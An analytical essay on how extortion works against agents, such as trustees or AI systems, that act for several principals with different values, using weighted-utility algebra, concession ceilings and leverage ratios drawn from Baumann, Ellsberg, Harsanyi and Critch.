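# Whether an agent that acts for several principals can be extorted through the one who would concede

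## Threats, concessions and agents that act for several principals

Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain something that the target would otherwise keep. The usual models have two parties, each with a single set of preferences, but many real targets do not fit these models. A trustee, a government or a software agent may act for people who want and fear different things, and an outsider can choose which of those fears to exploit.

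Suppose a trust manages 100 million dollars for a large family. Most of the members want the fund to grow, but a minority cares above all about preventing suffering, including that of animals. The trustee has instructions to act on the wishes of both groups. The owner of some empty barns writes to the trustee, threatening to fill them with 200,000 hens and keep the hens in misery unless the trust pays her 5 million dollars. She has no buyer for the eggs and expects to lose half a million dollars if she goes ahead. The members who want growth would ignore the letter, but the minority would pay if the money were theirs alone.

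The family members are the trustee's *principals*. A principal is any person, group or value system on whose behalf an agent acts. The trustee is a *combined agent* if his choices follow from the utilities of all the principals taken together. A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is by one principal's standards. The barn owner is an *extortioner*, an outsider who tries to obtain a concession by threatening harm that she would not otherwise do. Her *demand* is the 5 million dollars. Causing suffering takes few resources, which may be why she wrote about hens rather than the fund's returns.

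### Extortion, trade and the default

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann breaks the simplest case into three moves. First, the threatener decides how large a threat to make, if any. The target then gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or drops it. Baumann writes about risks of suffering on a very large scale, and he is interested in extortion because of the harm done when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out.

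These moves amount to extortion only if both parties rank the outcomes in a particular way against a *default*, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat. The extortioner prefers a concession to the default, since otherwise she has no reason to make the threat, and prefers the default to execution, because she loses something by carrying the threat out. The target prefers the default to a concession, and a concession to execution. The most important condition is that execution leaves the target worse off than the default. A car dealer who insists on his price "or no sale" makes a threat of a sort, but it doesn't meet this condition, because a buyer who refuses goes home with the same money and the same old car.

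Baumann similarly defines trade as a change in what both parties do that leaves each better off than the default, and extortion as a threat to make the other party worse off than the default unless that party hands over resources. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the threatener too, or at least does not help her. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but it is only a response to something harmful or uncooperative that the other side did.

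All of this depends on the default, a notion Baumann concedes is vague. One possible reading he offers is that the default is what a party would do if it simply maximised its own utility. By that reading the barn owner is an extortioner, since her barns would stand empty if she had never heard of the trust. If she instead already ran an egg farm at a profit and the trust paid her to close it, that would be a purchase, and nobody would end up below the default. The case is less clear if she built the farm last year for a very thin profit, partly because she had heard that the trust buys farms out. On the day of the offer her payoffs would be the same as any other farmer's, so whether she is extorting the trust depends on how far back one looks for the default.

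Philosophers who write about coercion have the same trouble with baselines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describe Gorr's attempt to limit which of the target's preferences may count towards the baseline. They must concern what the other party might do, not what that party might leave undone. Without such a limit, a shopkeeper who doesn't give away his goods would be threatening his customers. But the notes also describe a drug dealer who will stop selling to an addicted regular unless the customer assaults someone for him. Few people would call this ordinary commerce, even though the dealer, like the shopkeeper, is only withholding goods.

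Payoffs alone don't distinguish extortion from trade. Baumann points out that once a threat has been made, the two parties are like people bargaining over gains from trade, because any settlement leaves both better off than carrying out the threat would. The difference is in what other people learn from the settlement, since giving in to extortion invites more extortion and striking good bargains invites more bargains. This suggests a rough test, which is whether the target would be better off if everybody knew that it never accepts offers of this kind. The trust would gain from such a reputation with the barn owner, who would not have written, but would lose from it with honest sellers. The test also has odd cases. On Baumann's definition, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if a pure egoist would by default walk past, yet most people accept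 such laws because the average person gains from them.

An agent committed to refusing extortion would have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers in each case. Every extortioner has a motive to make a threat look like an offer by arguing that, without their involvement, the outcome would have been worse than it appears.

### Baumann's three ratios

In a companion post, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann asks when extortion is worth attempting. In one example, Alice and Bob each own 10,000 dollars and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her 500 dollars to press. She demands 1,000 dollars from Bob in exchange for not pressing it.

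| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob pays | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| No threat (the default) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | 9,500 | 0 |

The ratio r1 is what the threatener can gain divided by what she can lose. Alice could gain 1,000 dollars and lose 500, so r1 = 2. If pressing the button cost her 5,000 dollars, r1 would fall to 0.2 and her threat would look much less plausible. Alice hopes never to bear this loss. Slantchev observes in *Credible Commitments* that someone who makes a threat bears a loss when it fails to move the opponent, whereas someone who makes a promise bears a loss when it works.

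The relevant figure for Bob is r2, his loss from giving in divided by the additional loss he would suffer if he refused and Alice pressed the button. Paying costs him 1,000 dollars and refusing could cost him 9,000 more, so r2 is about 0.11. If the demand were 10 dollars, r2 would be about 0.001, and Bob might pay without much thought. If it were 9,000 dollars, r2 would be 9, and he would have good reason to refuse because paying would be almost as bad as the threatened loss.

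The last ratio, t, is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener. The button destroys $10,000 of Bob's money and $500 of Alice's, so t = 20. If it destroyed all of her money as well as his, t would be 1. Baumann thinks such a threat would lack credibility, though he sees no fundamental obstacle to it.

His rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if r1 is above 1, r2 is below 1 and t is above 1. A counterthreat can make one of these conditions fail. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys 2,000 of Alice's dollars and 1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. This lowers t from 20 to 4.4, which is still well above 1, but r1 drops to 0.4. An extortioner can adjust the ratios too. If she can make the threat larger at a proportionate cost to herself, t stays the same and both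 r1 and r2 fall, but only the fall in r2 helps her.

Baumann expects these thresholds but does not derive any of them. The value 1 has no special significance until someone adds probabilities to the analysis.

### How likely the threat must be

Daniel Ellsberg had focused on probability in a lecture of March 1959, which the RAND Corporation reprinted as Ellsberg (1968), *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. In his game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. Threats are inherently implausible because punishing the victim also harms the threatener, and a rational threatener would seem to have no reason to do it once the threat has failed. She must therefore make the threat plausible enough, and Ellsberg lists four ways to do so. She can bind herself irrevocably, as the barn owner would by signing an uncancellable contract for the hens. She can put up a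 forfeit that she loses if she backs down. She can leave the victim unsure what would be rational for her. She can also appear irrational, as some threateners do because they are irrational.

How plausible is enough depends on the size of the demand. A victim who refuses runs a risk of punishment, and a victim who complies takes a certain loss. If p is the probability that the threatener will punish a refusal, a victim who goes by expected utility complies when

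demand < p × harm,

with both sides of the inequality in the victim's own utility. For Bob this is 1,000 < p × 10,000, so he pays once he thinks the chance of Alice pressing the button is above one in ten. (The inequality assumes that payment really does end the threat.) Ellsberg himself was wary of leaning on such sums. The payoffs and the risks are estimates in somebody's head, and he concluded that successful blackmail is an art, beyond the reach of logic.

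Still, the inequality partly explains Baumann's thresholds. By a little algebra that is not in his post, the target becomes willing to pay at a probability of r2 / (1 + r2). This is one in ten when r2 is 0.11, one half when r2 is 1, and nine in ten when r2 is 9. Similarly, if Alice is sure to press the button after a refusal, she gains on average from threatening when the chance that Bob gives in is above 1 / (1 + r1). That is one third for her, and it would be one half if r1 were 1. The thresholds for r1 and r2 therefore mark the points at which a probability of one half is enough. They are sensible rough cutoffs, but an extortioner with r1 at 0.5 still makes money from targets who pay three times out of four.

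If every dollar that Bob gives up reaches Alice, the ratio t equals r1 × (1 + 1/r2), which is 2 × 10 = 20 in the example. In that case t exceeds 2 whenever r1 and r2 pass their tests, so it adds no further condition. When the harm is not a matter of money, t is harder to calculate because it divides one party's utility by another's, and the two may have no common unit. This problem does not affect r1 and r2, which each compare two amounts within one party's utility, so the scale of that utility makes no difference. Alice's and Bob's utilities can both be measured in dollars. But the barn owner would lose half a million dollars, while the minority would lose something it does not count in dollars, so t has no value until somebody decides how to compare the two losses.

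Baumann leaves open what happens when there are many threateners and targets with different utility functions. He wonders whether a target could protect itself by splitting into many agents that coordinate their response, but adds that joining together might be the better strategy. A combined agent that acts for several principals is an example of joining together.

### Adding the principals together

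Suppose that the trustee settles disagreements in the family by arithmetic. He multiplies each principal's utility u by a number w, which is that principal's *weight*, adds up the results, and chooses whatever gives the highest expected total:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The utilities in this sum come from choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the method with a choice of fruit. Someone likes bananas most, then strawberries, then coconuts. If she is indifferent between a certain strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry lies halfway up her scale. If she would swap the strawberry for a slim chance of a banana, it lies near the bottom. The method also works for fears. If a member of the minority would turn down a doubling of the fund because it brought a one-in-a-thousand risk of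 the hens, then on her scale the hens lie at least roughly a thousand times as far below the present situation as the doubling lies above it.

The best-known argument for adding utilities in this way is the aggregation theorem that Harsanyi (1955) published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a version for a fixed population and a fixed set of possible outcomes, with three assumptions about how to rank lotteries over those outcomes:

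- Each individual's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, which for a combined agent is the agent's own, obeys them too.
- If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the overall ranking, and if in addition some individual finds it better, the overall ranking puts it strictly higher. (Economists call this the ex ante Pareto condition.)

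The axioms require that a ranking cover every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, stay the same when both lotteries in a pair are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion, and have no sudden jumps as probabilities change. Given all this, the overall ranking must match the ranking by some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's original theorem used a weaker Pareto condition, which covered only cases where everyone is indifferent, and it allowed zero or negative weights. An agent that gave a principal zero weight would be unmoved by threats to harm her, and one that gave her negative weight would prefer that they be carried out. The stronger condition rules out both zero and negative weights. They also note that Harsanyi's proof needed an assumption he did not state until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one person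 can occur together with any outcome for another. The original theorem holds without it, but the weights are then no longer unique, which also matters for an agent under threat.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the result to a single AI system that acts for a whole population. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that such a system should pursue what people would want on fuller reflection.) The post argues for the weighted sum on the grounds that a system built on any other rule may choose something that everyone considers worse. One commenter objected with an example of two parties fighting over the universe, each with a 30 per cent chance of winning. One wants to turn nearly all of it into paperclips, the other into staples. Both would welcome an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two goals, but not one that simply adopts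 the rival's goal. An agent that obeys expected utility theory, however, cannot value the coin toss above both of its results. Ensuring that no principal is worse off in expectation than she would be without the agent may therefore require dropping the assumption that the agent itself obeys the axioms. The objection seems sound to me as a limit on what the theorem can recommend, though it does not refute the theorem.

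Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because each person's utility comes from her own ranking of gambles, and these rankings provide no way to compare one person's utility with another's. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's presentation, a person's weight depends on how good it is overall that she gets the best outcome on her scale while the other person gets the worst on his, which somebody has to judge.

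A weight also means nothing until the utility scales are fixed. Two advisers to the trust could write down the same minority preferences, one with the hens at −1 and the other with the hens at −1,000 and every other number larger in proportion. If each then gives the minority a weight of 0.3 and leaves the majority's numbers alone, both have described the minority correctly, and both weighted sums satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions. But a trustee who follows the second adviser will give up a thousand times as much of what the majority wants in order to keep the barns empty.

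The barn owner's letter raises two questions about a combined agent that maximises U with positive weights. Let every principal's utility be zero at the default, and let the extortioner demand an amount D of the agent's resources. Suppose that one principal would rather give up D than face the threat if the agent held the same resources and acted for her alone. The first question is whether the combined agent would also give up D. The second is how high its *concession ceiling* is, which is the largest demand it would rather meet than see the threat carried out.

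## Work out whether the combined agent would concede

A few lines of algebra extend Ellsberg's test for a single victim, demand < p × harm, to a combined agent.

### The concession condition

Suppose that the extortioner makes a single, non-negotiable demand and that conceding reliably ends the threat. If the agent refuses, she carries out the threat with probability p and otherwise does nothing. Let the harm hᵢ be how far principal i's utility falls below the default if she carries it out. Let kᵢ be how far principal i's utility falls for each unit of resources the agent gives up, so that meeting a demand of D units lowers it by D × kᵢ.

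If the agent refuses, the expected value of its weighted sum is −p × Σ wᵢhᵢ, where Σ means adding up over all the principals. If it pays, the value is −D × Σ wᵢkᵢ. Call Σ wᵢkᵢ the weighted cost of one conceded unit, or K for short. The agent would rather pay when

p × Σ wᵢhᵢ > D × K,

and its concession ceiling C is therefore

C = p × Σ wᵢhᵢ / K.

Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves C unchanged, so one can always choose weights that add up to 1.

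The cost kᵢ has to cover everything principal i loses when the agent pays, including through what the extortioner does with the money. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann imagines terrorists who hold an American journalist and demand a million dollars. He thinks it unclear whether the US government should pay, even if the threat is credible and the government values her life at much more than a million. One of his reasons is that the money would make the terrorists more powerful. Similarly, the minority in the family trust might expect the barn owner to spend 5 million dollars on more hens, which would raise their kᵢ and lower the trust's ceiling.

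The formula also treats every unit as equally valuable, which is reasonable when the demand is small compared with the agent's resources. If the last units matter more than the first, the formula overstates how much the agent would give up under a very large threat.

### Dilution

Each principal's individual ceiling, p × hᵢ / kᵢ, is the most the agent would pay if it acted for that principal alone. Suppose every principal would refuse a demand D on the pool. Then p × hᵢ ≤ D × kᵢ for each of them. Multiplying each inequality by the principal's weight and adding them up gives p × Σ wᵢhᵢ ≤ D × K, so the combined agent also refuses. As long as everyone agrees on p, merging never produces a concession that none of the principals would have made.

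If some principals would concede and others would not, the combined ceiling is an average of the individual ceilings, in which principal i's share is wᵢkᵢ / K. When a threat harms only one principal, the other ceilings are zero, so the combined ceiling is that principal's ceiling multiplied by its share. If all principals value the resources equally, each one's share is its weight, so a principal with a tenth of the weight adds a tenth of its own ceiling to the combined ceiling.

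Merging dilutes one principal's fear only if the others don't share it. If ten principals with equal weights all dread a threat equally, the average of their ceilings equals each one's ceiling, so merging doesn't lower it. If a principal doesn't care about the resources at all, its kᵢ is zero, and an agent acting for it alone would hand over everything to avoid the slightest harm. The combined ceiling is still finite as long as some principal with positive weight cares about the resources.

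A real agent's utility may match the weighted sum only roughly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that Harsanyi's conclusion holds approximately when his assumptions nearly hold. If the agent's utility is within ε of the weighted sum in every outcome, its ceiling can differ from C by at most 2ε / K, because the agent compares paying with refusing and its utility for each can be off by ε.

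### A pool of 100 units

Suppose there is a pool of 100 units and two principals, A and S. A cares only about the pool, while S also dreads suffering. Each unit is worth 1 to each of them, and A has a weight of 0.9 and S has 0.1, so K = 1. An extortioner demands 5 units. If the agent refuses, she is certain (p = 1) to cause suffering that harms S by 200 and A not at all, which would use up 5 units of her own.

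| Outcome | A's utility | S's utility | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threat (the default) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent pays 5 units | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| The agent refuses and she goes ahead | 0 | −200 | −20 |

The agent pays, and it would have paid up to 20. It would pay nothing if it acted for A alone, and the whole pool if it acted for S alone. The leverage ratio is the concession ceiling divided by the extortioner's cost of carrying out the threat, which here is 20 / 5 = 4. If a unit is a million dollars, the barn owner would lose only half a unit by carrying out her threat, so the same ceiling would give her a ratio of 40.

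The agent would concede the 5 units even if S's weight were well below 0.1. It concedes once S's weight times 200 exceeds 5, which happens at any weight above 0.025. A could therefore hold 97 per cent of the weight and the agent would still concede, even though A gains nothing from conceding and a majority vote would have rejected it.

Bob was willing to pay once the chance of punishment passed one in ten. Casselman calls this threshold the critical probability in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. For the combined agent it is D × K / Σ wᵢhᵢ, or one in four for a demand of 5 units. For S alone it would be one in forty. Because S's weight and the probability of punishment enter the condition only as a product, halving the weight has the same effect on the agent's decision as halving the probability.

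The ceiling of 20 depends on who bears the loss when the agent pays from the pool. Suppose each unit the agent gives up costs A 0.9 and S 0.1, as it would if they drew incomes from the pool in those proportions. K is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the ceiling rises to about 24. The agent is willing to pay more because S now gives up less of its own income to escape the harm.

Because paying invites more extortion, it can also bring a loss, F, that does not depend on the size of the demand. F is measured in the agent's weighted sum, and it lowers the ceiling to (p × Σ wᵢhᵢ − F) / K. An F of 20 would be enough to make the agent in the example refuse every demand. If a first payment of 5 units brought four more letters that each cost the agent another 5, the total cost would be 25.

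An agent might create such a loss on purpose. According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), an artificial general intelligence could make itself a poor target by publicly changing its utility function so that it strongly dislikes giving in to blackmail. The paper adds that this would not be straightforward, because the system might still want the option of bribing some of its enemies into an alliance. It would need to dislike giving in to blackmail without also disliking offering bribes, so it would again have to tell threats from offers.

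### One pool or separate holdings

In late 1958 a woman in New York handed a bank teller a note in which she threatened to throw acid in his face and have somebody shot. He gave her $3,420. Ellsberg used the story in his lecture, and Casselman retells it. The teller was, in a sense, a combined agent, because he was protecting both his employer's money and his own safety. If she had threatened him in the street, she could have taken only what he was carrying.

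The same holds for A and S. Suppose they had never merged, A owned 90 units and S owned 10, and neither could spend the other's. A would pay nothing to stop the suffering. S would pay up to its ceiling, but never more than 10. With p = 1, the most an extortioner can get in each case is as follows.

| Harm to S | From S alone, owning 10 units | From the combined agent, owning 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
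| 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

If the harm is between 10 and 100, S on its own would give up everything it owns, while the combined agent would give up less than 10 units. Merging therefore reduces what the extortioner can take, as it also does for harms below 10. Above 100, merging increases what she can take, because the combined agent can spend A's money in response to S's fear, even though it gives that fear only a tenth of its original weight. The switch comes at the size of the whole pool, here 100, whenever S's weight matches its share of the resources. If S had kept its weight of 0.1 but contributed only 2 units, merging would increase what the extortioner can take for any harm above 20.

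So A has most to worry about when the possible harm is very large. S's position is less clear. If S is acting alone and an extortioner insists on 15 units, S can't pay and suffers the full 200. The combined agent would pay, and S would avoid the harm. But if S were acting alone, an extortioner who knew that S owned only 10 units might not have bothered to prepare so large a threat.

Baumann considers a related case in which Alice's button destroys 1,000 dollars belonging to each of ten people instead of 10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten don't coordinate, she can extort them one at a time, and he suggests ransomware as a possible example. If they do coordinate, she has less to gain from each victim but just as much to lose when the others retaliate. Threatening all ten at once is also difficult, because each may refuse in the hope that the others will pay.

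Baumann assumes that the ten people have the same values, but A and S have different values. While they own their resources separately, A has little reason to help S retaliate, unless A objects to extortion as such. Baumann thinks this general objection is especially valuable for people with rare values, since most others wouldn't care about the particular harm. Merging gives A a financial reason to care about threats against S. However, a group is hard to extort when each member can wait for someone else to concede, and merging removes this protection because a single agent decides for everyone.

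### Giving the fearful principal less weight

A designer who worries about A's money might cut S's weight, say from 0.1 to 0.01. The combined agent would then concede at most 2 units to prevent a harm of 200 to S, so an extortioner who wants 20 units has to threaten a harm of 2,000. If her costs grow in proportion, carrying out that threat would cost her 50, and her leverage ratio falls from 4 to 0.4. The smaller threat gives her the same ratio, since 2 / 5 is also 0.4. When costs are proportional to harm, the ratio is proportional to S's weight, whatever the size of the threat.

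A ratio of 0.4 makes extortion less attractive without ruling it out. If the agent is certain to concede, the extortioner gains up to 20 units and never has to spend the 50. The ratio matters when she is unsure that the agent will concede. If she demands the whole ceiling, the leverage ratio is the same as Baumann's r1. If she is also certain to punish a refusal, she breaks even when the chance of a concession is 20 per cent with S's weight at 0.1, and about 71 per cent with it at 0.01. The agent may also doubt that she would spend 50 units after failing to get 20, and any fall in p lowers the ceiling further.

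This protection has two disadvantages for S. With a weight of 0.1, the agent would have spent up to 20 units to prevent an accident that caused S the same suffering as the threat, but with a weight of 0.01 it would spend only up to 2. And if the extortioner scales up her threat and the agent refuses, S suffers a harm of 2,000 rather than 200.

The protection also depends heavily on how much it costs to make a threat larger. With barns full of hens, the cost is probably close to proportional to the harm, because twice as many hens need roughly twice as much space and feed. Spreading an animal disease would be different, since an outbreak can grow without any more spending. Suppose that the first 200 of harm costs the extortioner 5 units and every further 100 costs only 0.1. A harm of 2,000 then costs her 6.8 units, and the leverage ratio is about 2.9 despite the lower weight. If the cost is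 5 units however great the harm, she can demand the entire pool by threatening a harm of 1,000 when S's weight is 0.1 or 10,000 when it is 0.01, and her leverage ratio is 20 both times. Unless the agent has a floor on how bad an outcome can count for S, cutting the weight only leads her to threaten a greater harm.

Lexical priority for S removes the protection. An agent with this rule compares outcomes by S's utility first and considers A only to break ties. No ordinary weights can reproduce the rule, and it violates the axiom that rankings have no sudden jumps as probabilities change. The agent's ceiling is then the same as S's, which in the example is more than the entire pool. If S cares only about suffering and not about the pool, the agent would hand over all 100 units to remove a one-in-a-million chance of the mildest harm. Designers already have tools to build agents of this general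 kind. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, mentions a 2015 paper by Wray and Zilberstein that introduced a lexicographic decision model, in which objectives have a strict order of priority, and two methods for solving it.

### When the principals disagree about the threat

All of this assumed that everybody agrees on p. In the trust, the minority might be certain that the barn owner means what she says while the majority thinks she is bluffing. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that everyone has the same probabilities.

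The agent could form a single probability of its own. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) give conditions under which a society's probabilities and utility are both linear combinations of its members' (*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*). Alternatively, the agent could judge the danger to each principal by that principal's own beliefs. Critch found that an agent must do this for its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, as each judges by their own beliefs. The concession condition then becomes Σ wᵢpᵢhᵢ > D × K, where pᵢ is the probability that principal i gives to execution.

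These approaches can give very different ceilings. The table uses the earlier example and assumes that the weights on beliefs are also 0.9 for A and 0.1 for S.

| Who takes the threat seriously | A's probability | S's probability | Ceiling with one averaged probability | Ceiling with each principal's own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 20 |
| A | 1 | 0.01 | about 18 | 0.2 |

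In the first row, the agent that uses the averaged probability refuses to pay 5 units, and the agent that uses each principal's own beliefs pays. A's doubts don't affect the second agent's decision because the threat doesn't harm A, so an extortioner has to convince only the principal who is afraid.

In the second row, the agent with the averaged probability pays 5 units even though neither principal would. A has nothing to fear, and S is almost sure that the extortioner is bluffing, so S expects to lose only 2 by refusing. The agent pays because it combines A's stronger belief in the threat with S's fear of it. This could not happen if the principals shared the same p.

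It may not be a mistake. Mongin, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that unanimity carries no authority when people agree on a choice for different reasons, as A and S do. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a similar distinction between tastes and beliefs. A trade that rests on different tastes is unobjectionable because tastes can't be wrong, but if it rests on incompatible beliefs, somebody may be mistaken. If A is right about the extortioner, paying 5 units spares S a loss of 200, but if S is right, the agent has given 5 units to a bluffer. A designer has to decide whether S's estimate of the danger to S should override A's.

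Economists have shown that this is hard to avoid. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts results by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin for groups whose members each maximise expected utility by their own beliefs. If those beliefs differ, a group that also maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must let one member dictate its preferences. The paper proves a further impossibility for more general kinds of preference. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second condition, equivalent to requiring that society find one option at least as good as another only if some individual does. Under this condition, an agent facing a threat would concede only if at least one principal would. The paper shows that a society can meet both conditions and still respect everybody's preferences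 only if its members share a single set of probabilities. Critch's agent avoids the dilemma because it has no overall probability of execution to apply to everyone's losses.

### Weights that move

A Pareto-optimal agent in Critch's sense also has to change its weights over time. Critch and Russell (2017) use a cake to explain why in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either cut the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets a value of 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed pair of weights can give both 27, because with fixed weights the robot has no reason to treat a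 red cake differently from a green one.

The robot can do this by multiplying each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the robot then saw. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights go from 0.5 each to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. The weighted sum is then 27 for giving Alice the whole cake and 20 for cutting it in half. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them. The proof assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs when they build the agent and still disagree.

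In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell tested this in a small simulated grid (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*). One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that one move in five slipped sideways. In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second principal's beliefs gave eight moves without a slip a probability of about 0.17, so by then it had lost about five sixths of its weight relative to the first. In a slippery world, the first move slipped, and the first principal's weight fell to zero because it had considered a slip impossible.

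Under this rule, a threat can raise the ceiling before the agent answers. Suppose S had put the chance of receiving such a threat at 20 per cent and A had put it at 5 per cent. S's values are easy to threaten, so S may well have thought about this more. When the letter arrives, S's weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.31, and the ceiling rises from 20 to about 62.

The weights move again after a refusal. Suppose that both principals had expected the letter equally, that S is certain the extortioner will punish a refusal, and that A puts the chance at one in ten. She demands 25 units, which is above the ceiling of 20, so the agent refuses. If she carries out the punishment, S's weight rises to about 0.53. If she then repeated the threat, the ceiling would be about 105, which is more than the agent owns. She could therefore treat the 5 units that the first punishment cost her as an investment.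 If she backs down instead, S loses all its weight because it was certain of something false. Nobody could then extort the agent through S, but the agent would also stop protecting S from anything else. S could avoid losing all its weight by never claiming to be certain.

A and S would both have accepted this bet in advance, each expecting to win, but the loser may regret it afterwards. Desai and colleagues had each losing principal estimate its future rewards, and the estimates collapsed once the agent began to favor the other principal. They note that such a principal may be tempted to end the cooperation. If A left with its 90 units, the extortioner would again face only S, which would have at most 10 units.

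Critch lists several problems that his theorem doesn't solve. One is that principals may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the agent's decisions affect them. For example, S could claim to find every threat credible to get the agent to pay, though S would lose weight whenever an extortioner backed down. The theorem also assumes that the agent's observations depend on the world and on its past actions, and not on what other people predict it will do. Critch warns that principals who ignore this might choose a policy open to "Newcomb-like extortions", named after a puzzle in which somebody predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. The barn owner's threat could be an extortion of this kind if she wrote to the trust because she had worked out that it would pay. The concession condition has the same gap, since it starts from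 a threat that somebody has already made.

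## Find whose values are cheapest to threaten

An extortioner who can choose between several threats does best to pick the one with the highest leverage ratio. To predict her choice, an assessor has to compare the acts she could threaten.

### Ranking the acts

The comparison takes five steps:

1. List the harmful acts that an outsider could carry out.
2. For each act, estimate how far every principal's utility would fall for each unit of resources the act costs the outsider. Call this gᵢ for principal i.
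3. Multiply each gᵢ by that principal's weight and add up the results.
4. Divide the total by K, the weighted cost of one conceded unit.
5. Rank the acts by the answer.

The answer, Σ wᵢgᵢ / K, is the act's leverage ratio if the extortioner is certain to carry out her threat. Otherwise, the ratio is p times that, and p may differ from one act to another.

Suppose the family trust has three groups of principals. R cares about the family's reputation, L about an old woodland, and S about preventing suffering. All three also value the trust's money, and each group loses 1 for every unit conceded, so K = 1.

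| Threatened act | Harm per unit of the extortioner's cost | Weight | Leverage ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A smear campaign | 2 to R | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Felling part of the woodland | 3 to L | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Causing suffering | 40 to S | 0.1 | 4 |

The extortioner would threaten to cause suffering, so the agent is easiest to extort through S, even though S has the smallest weight. L is cheaper to harm than R, but the smear campaign, which would harm R, still ranks above the felling, which would harm L, because R has twice L's weight.

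If R and L take over the freed weight in proportion to their own, cutting S's weight makes the trust harder to extort only until that weight falls to about 0.03. Below that, the smear campaign is the best threat, the highest leverage ratio is about 1.3, and further cuts only reduce S's protection.

The ranking has to cover acts rather than principals because one act can harm several principals at once. Suppose the extortioner could spread an animal disease and make it look as if the family had let it out of their woodland. For each unit of her cost, this harms S by 20, R by 3 and L by 2. Its leverage ratio is 2 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 4.4, the highest on the list, although it harms S only half as much as the act in the table does. An assessor who listed only each principal's worst fear would miss it. Removing S from the trust wouldn't solve the problem, because with weights of two thirds for R and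 one third for L, the disease would still have a ratio of about 2.7, twice that of the smear campaign.

Some acts harm one principal and please another. For example, if planning rules made the barn owner plant a belt of trees around her barns, and L gained 2 from this for each unit she spent, the ratio for causing suffering would drop from 4 to 3.4.

Costs also vary between outsiders. The barn owner already has empty barns, while anyone else would have to build or rent them. The assessor therefore needs a separate list for each kind of outsider, and should worry most about whoever can do the harm most cheaply.

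### Moorhouse and MacAskill on threats

The 40 in the table is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect a high figure for principals who are averse to suffering. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give some in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could trade their way to a very good future. They are optimistic about trade itself, since a minority that cares strongly about an improvement requiring few resources can offer an indifferent majority something in return for making it. But the same differences in values also create opportunities for threats. In their example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without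 Alice.

Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob likes, or to stop doing something that benefits him. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less concerned about such threats because they expect that threatening a specific harm would give her more leverage for the same resources. But they note that the law today helps people much less against threats to withhold a benefit.

The damage extortioners do when they carry out threats depends on how a moral view weighs bad things against good ones. Suppose carrying out threats uses up 1 per cent of all resources. If good and bad count equally, the future loses at most 2 percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources would have produced and one for the bad they produced instead. If bad things count a hundred times as heavily, the same 1 per cent makes the future worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill work through several kinds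 of view, assuming that carrying out threats takes a small but meaningful share of resources.

| How the view counts good and bad | Chance of a mostly great future |
| --- | --- |
| Value has an upper limit, good and bad go into one total, and bad doesn't weigh much more | Likely |
| The same, but bad weighs much more | Unlikely |
| Value has an upper limit, and good and bad have separate totals | Unlikely |
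| Value has no upper limit, and bad doesn't weigh much more | Uncertain |
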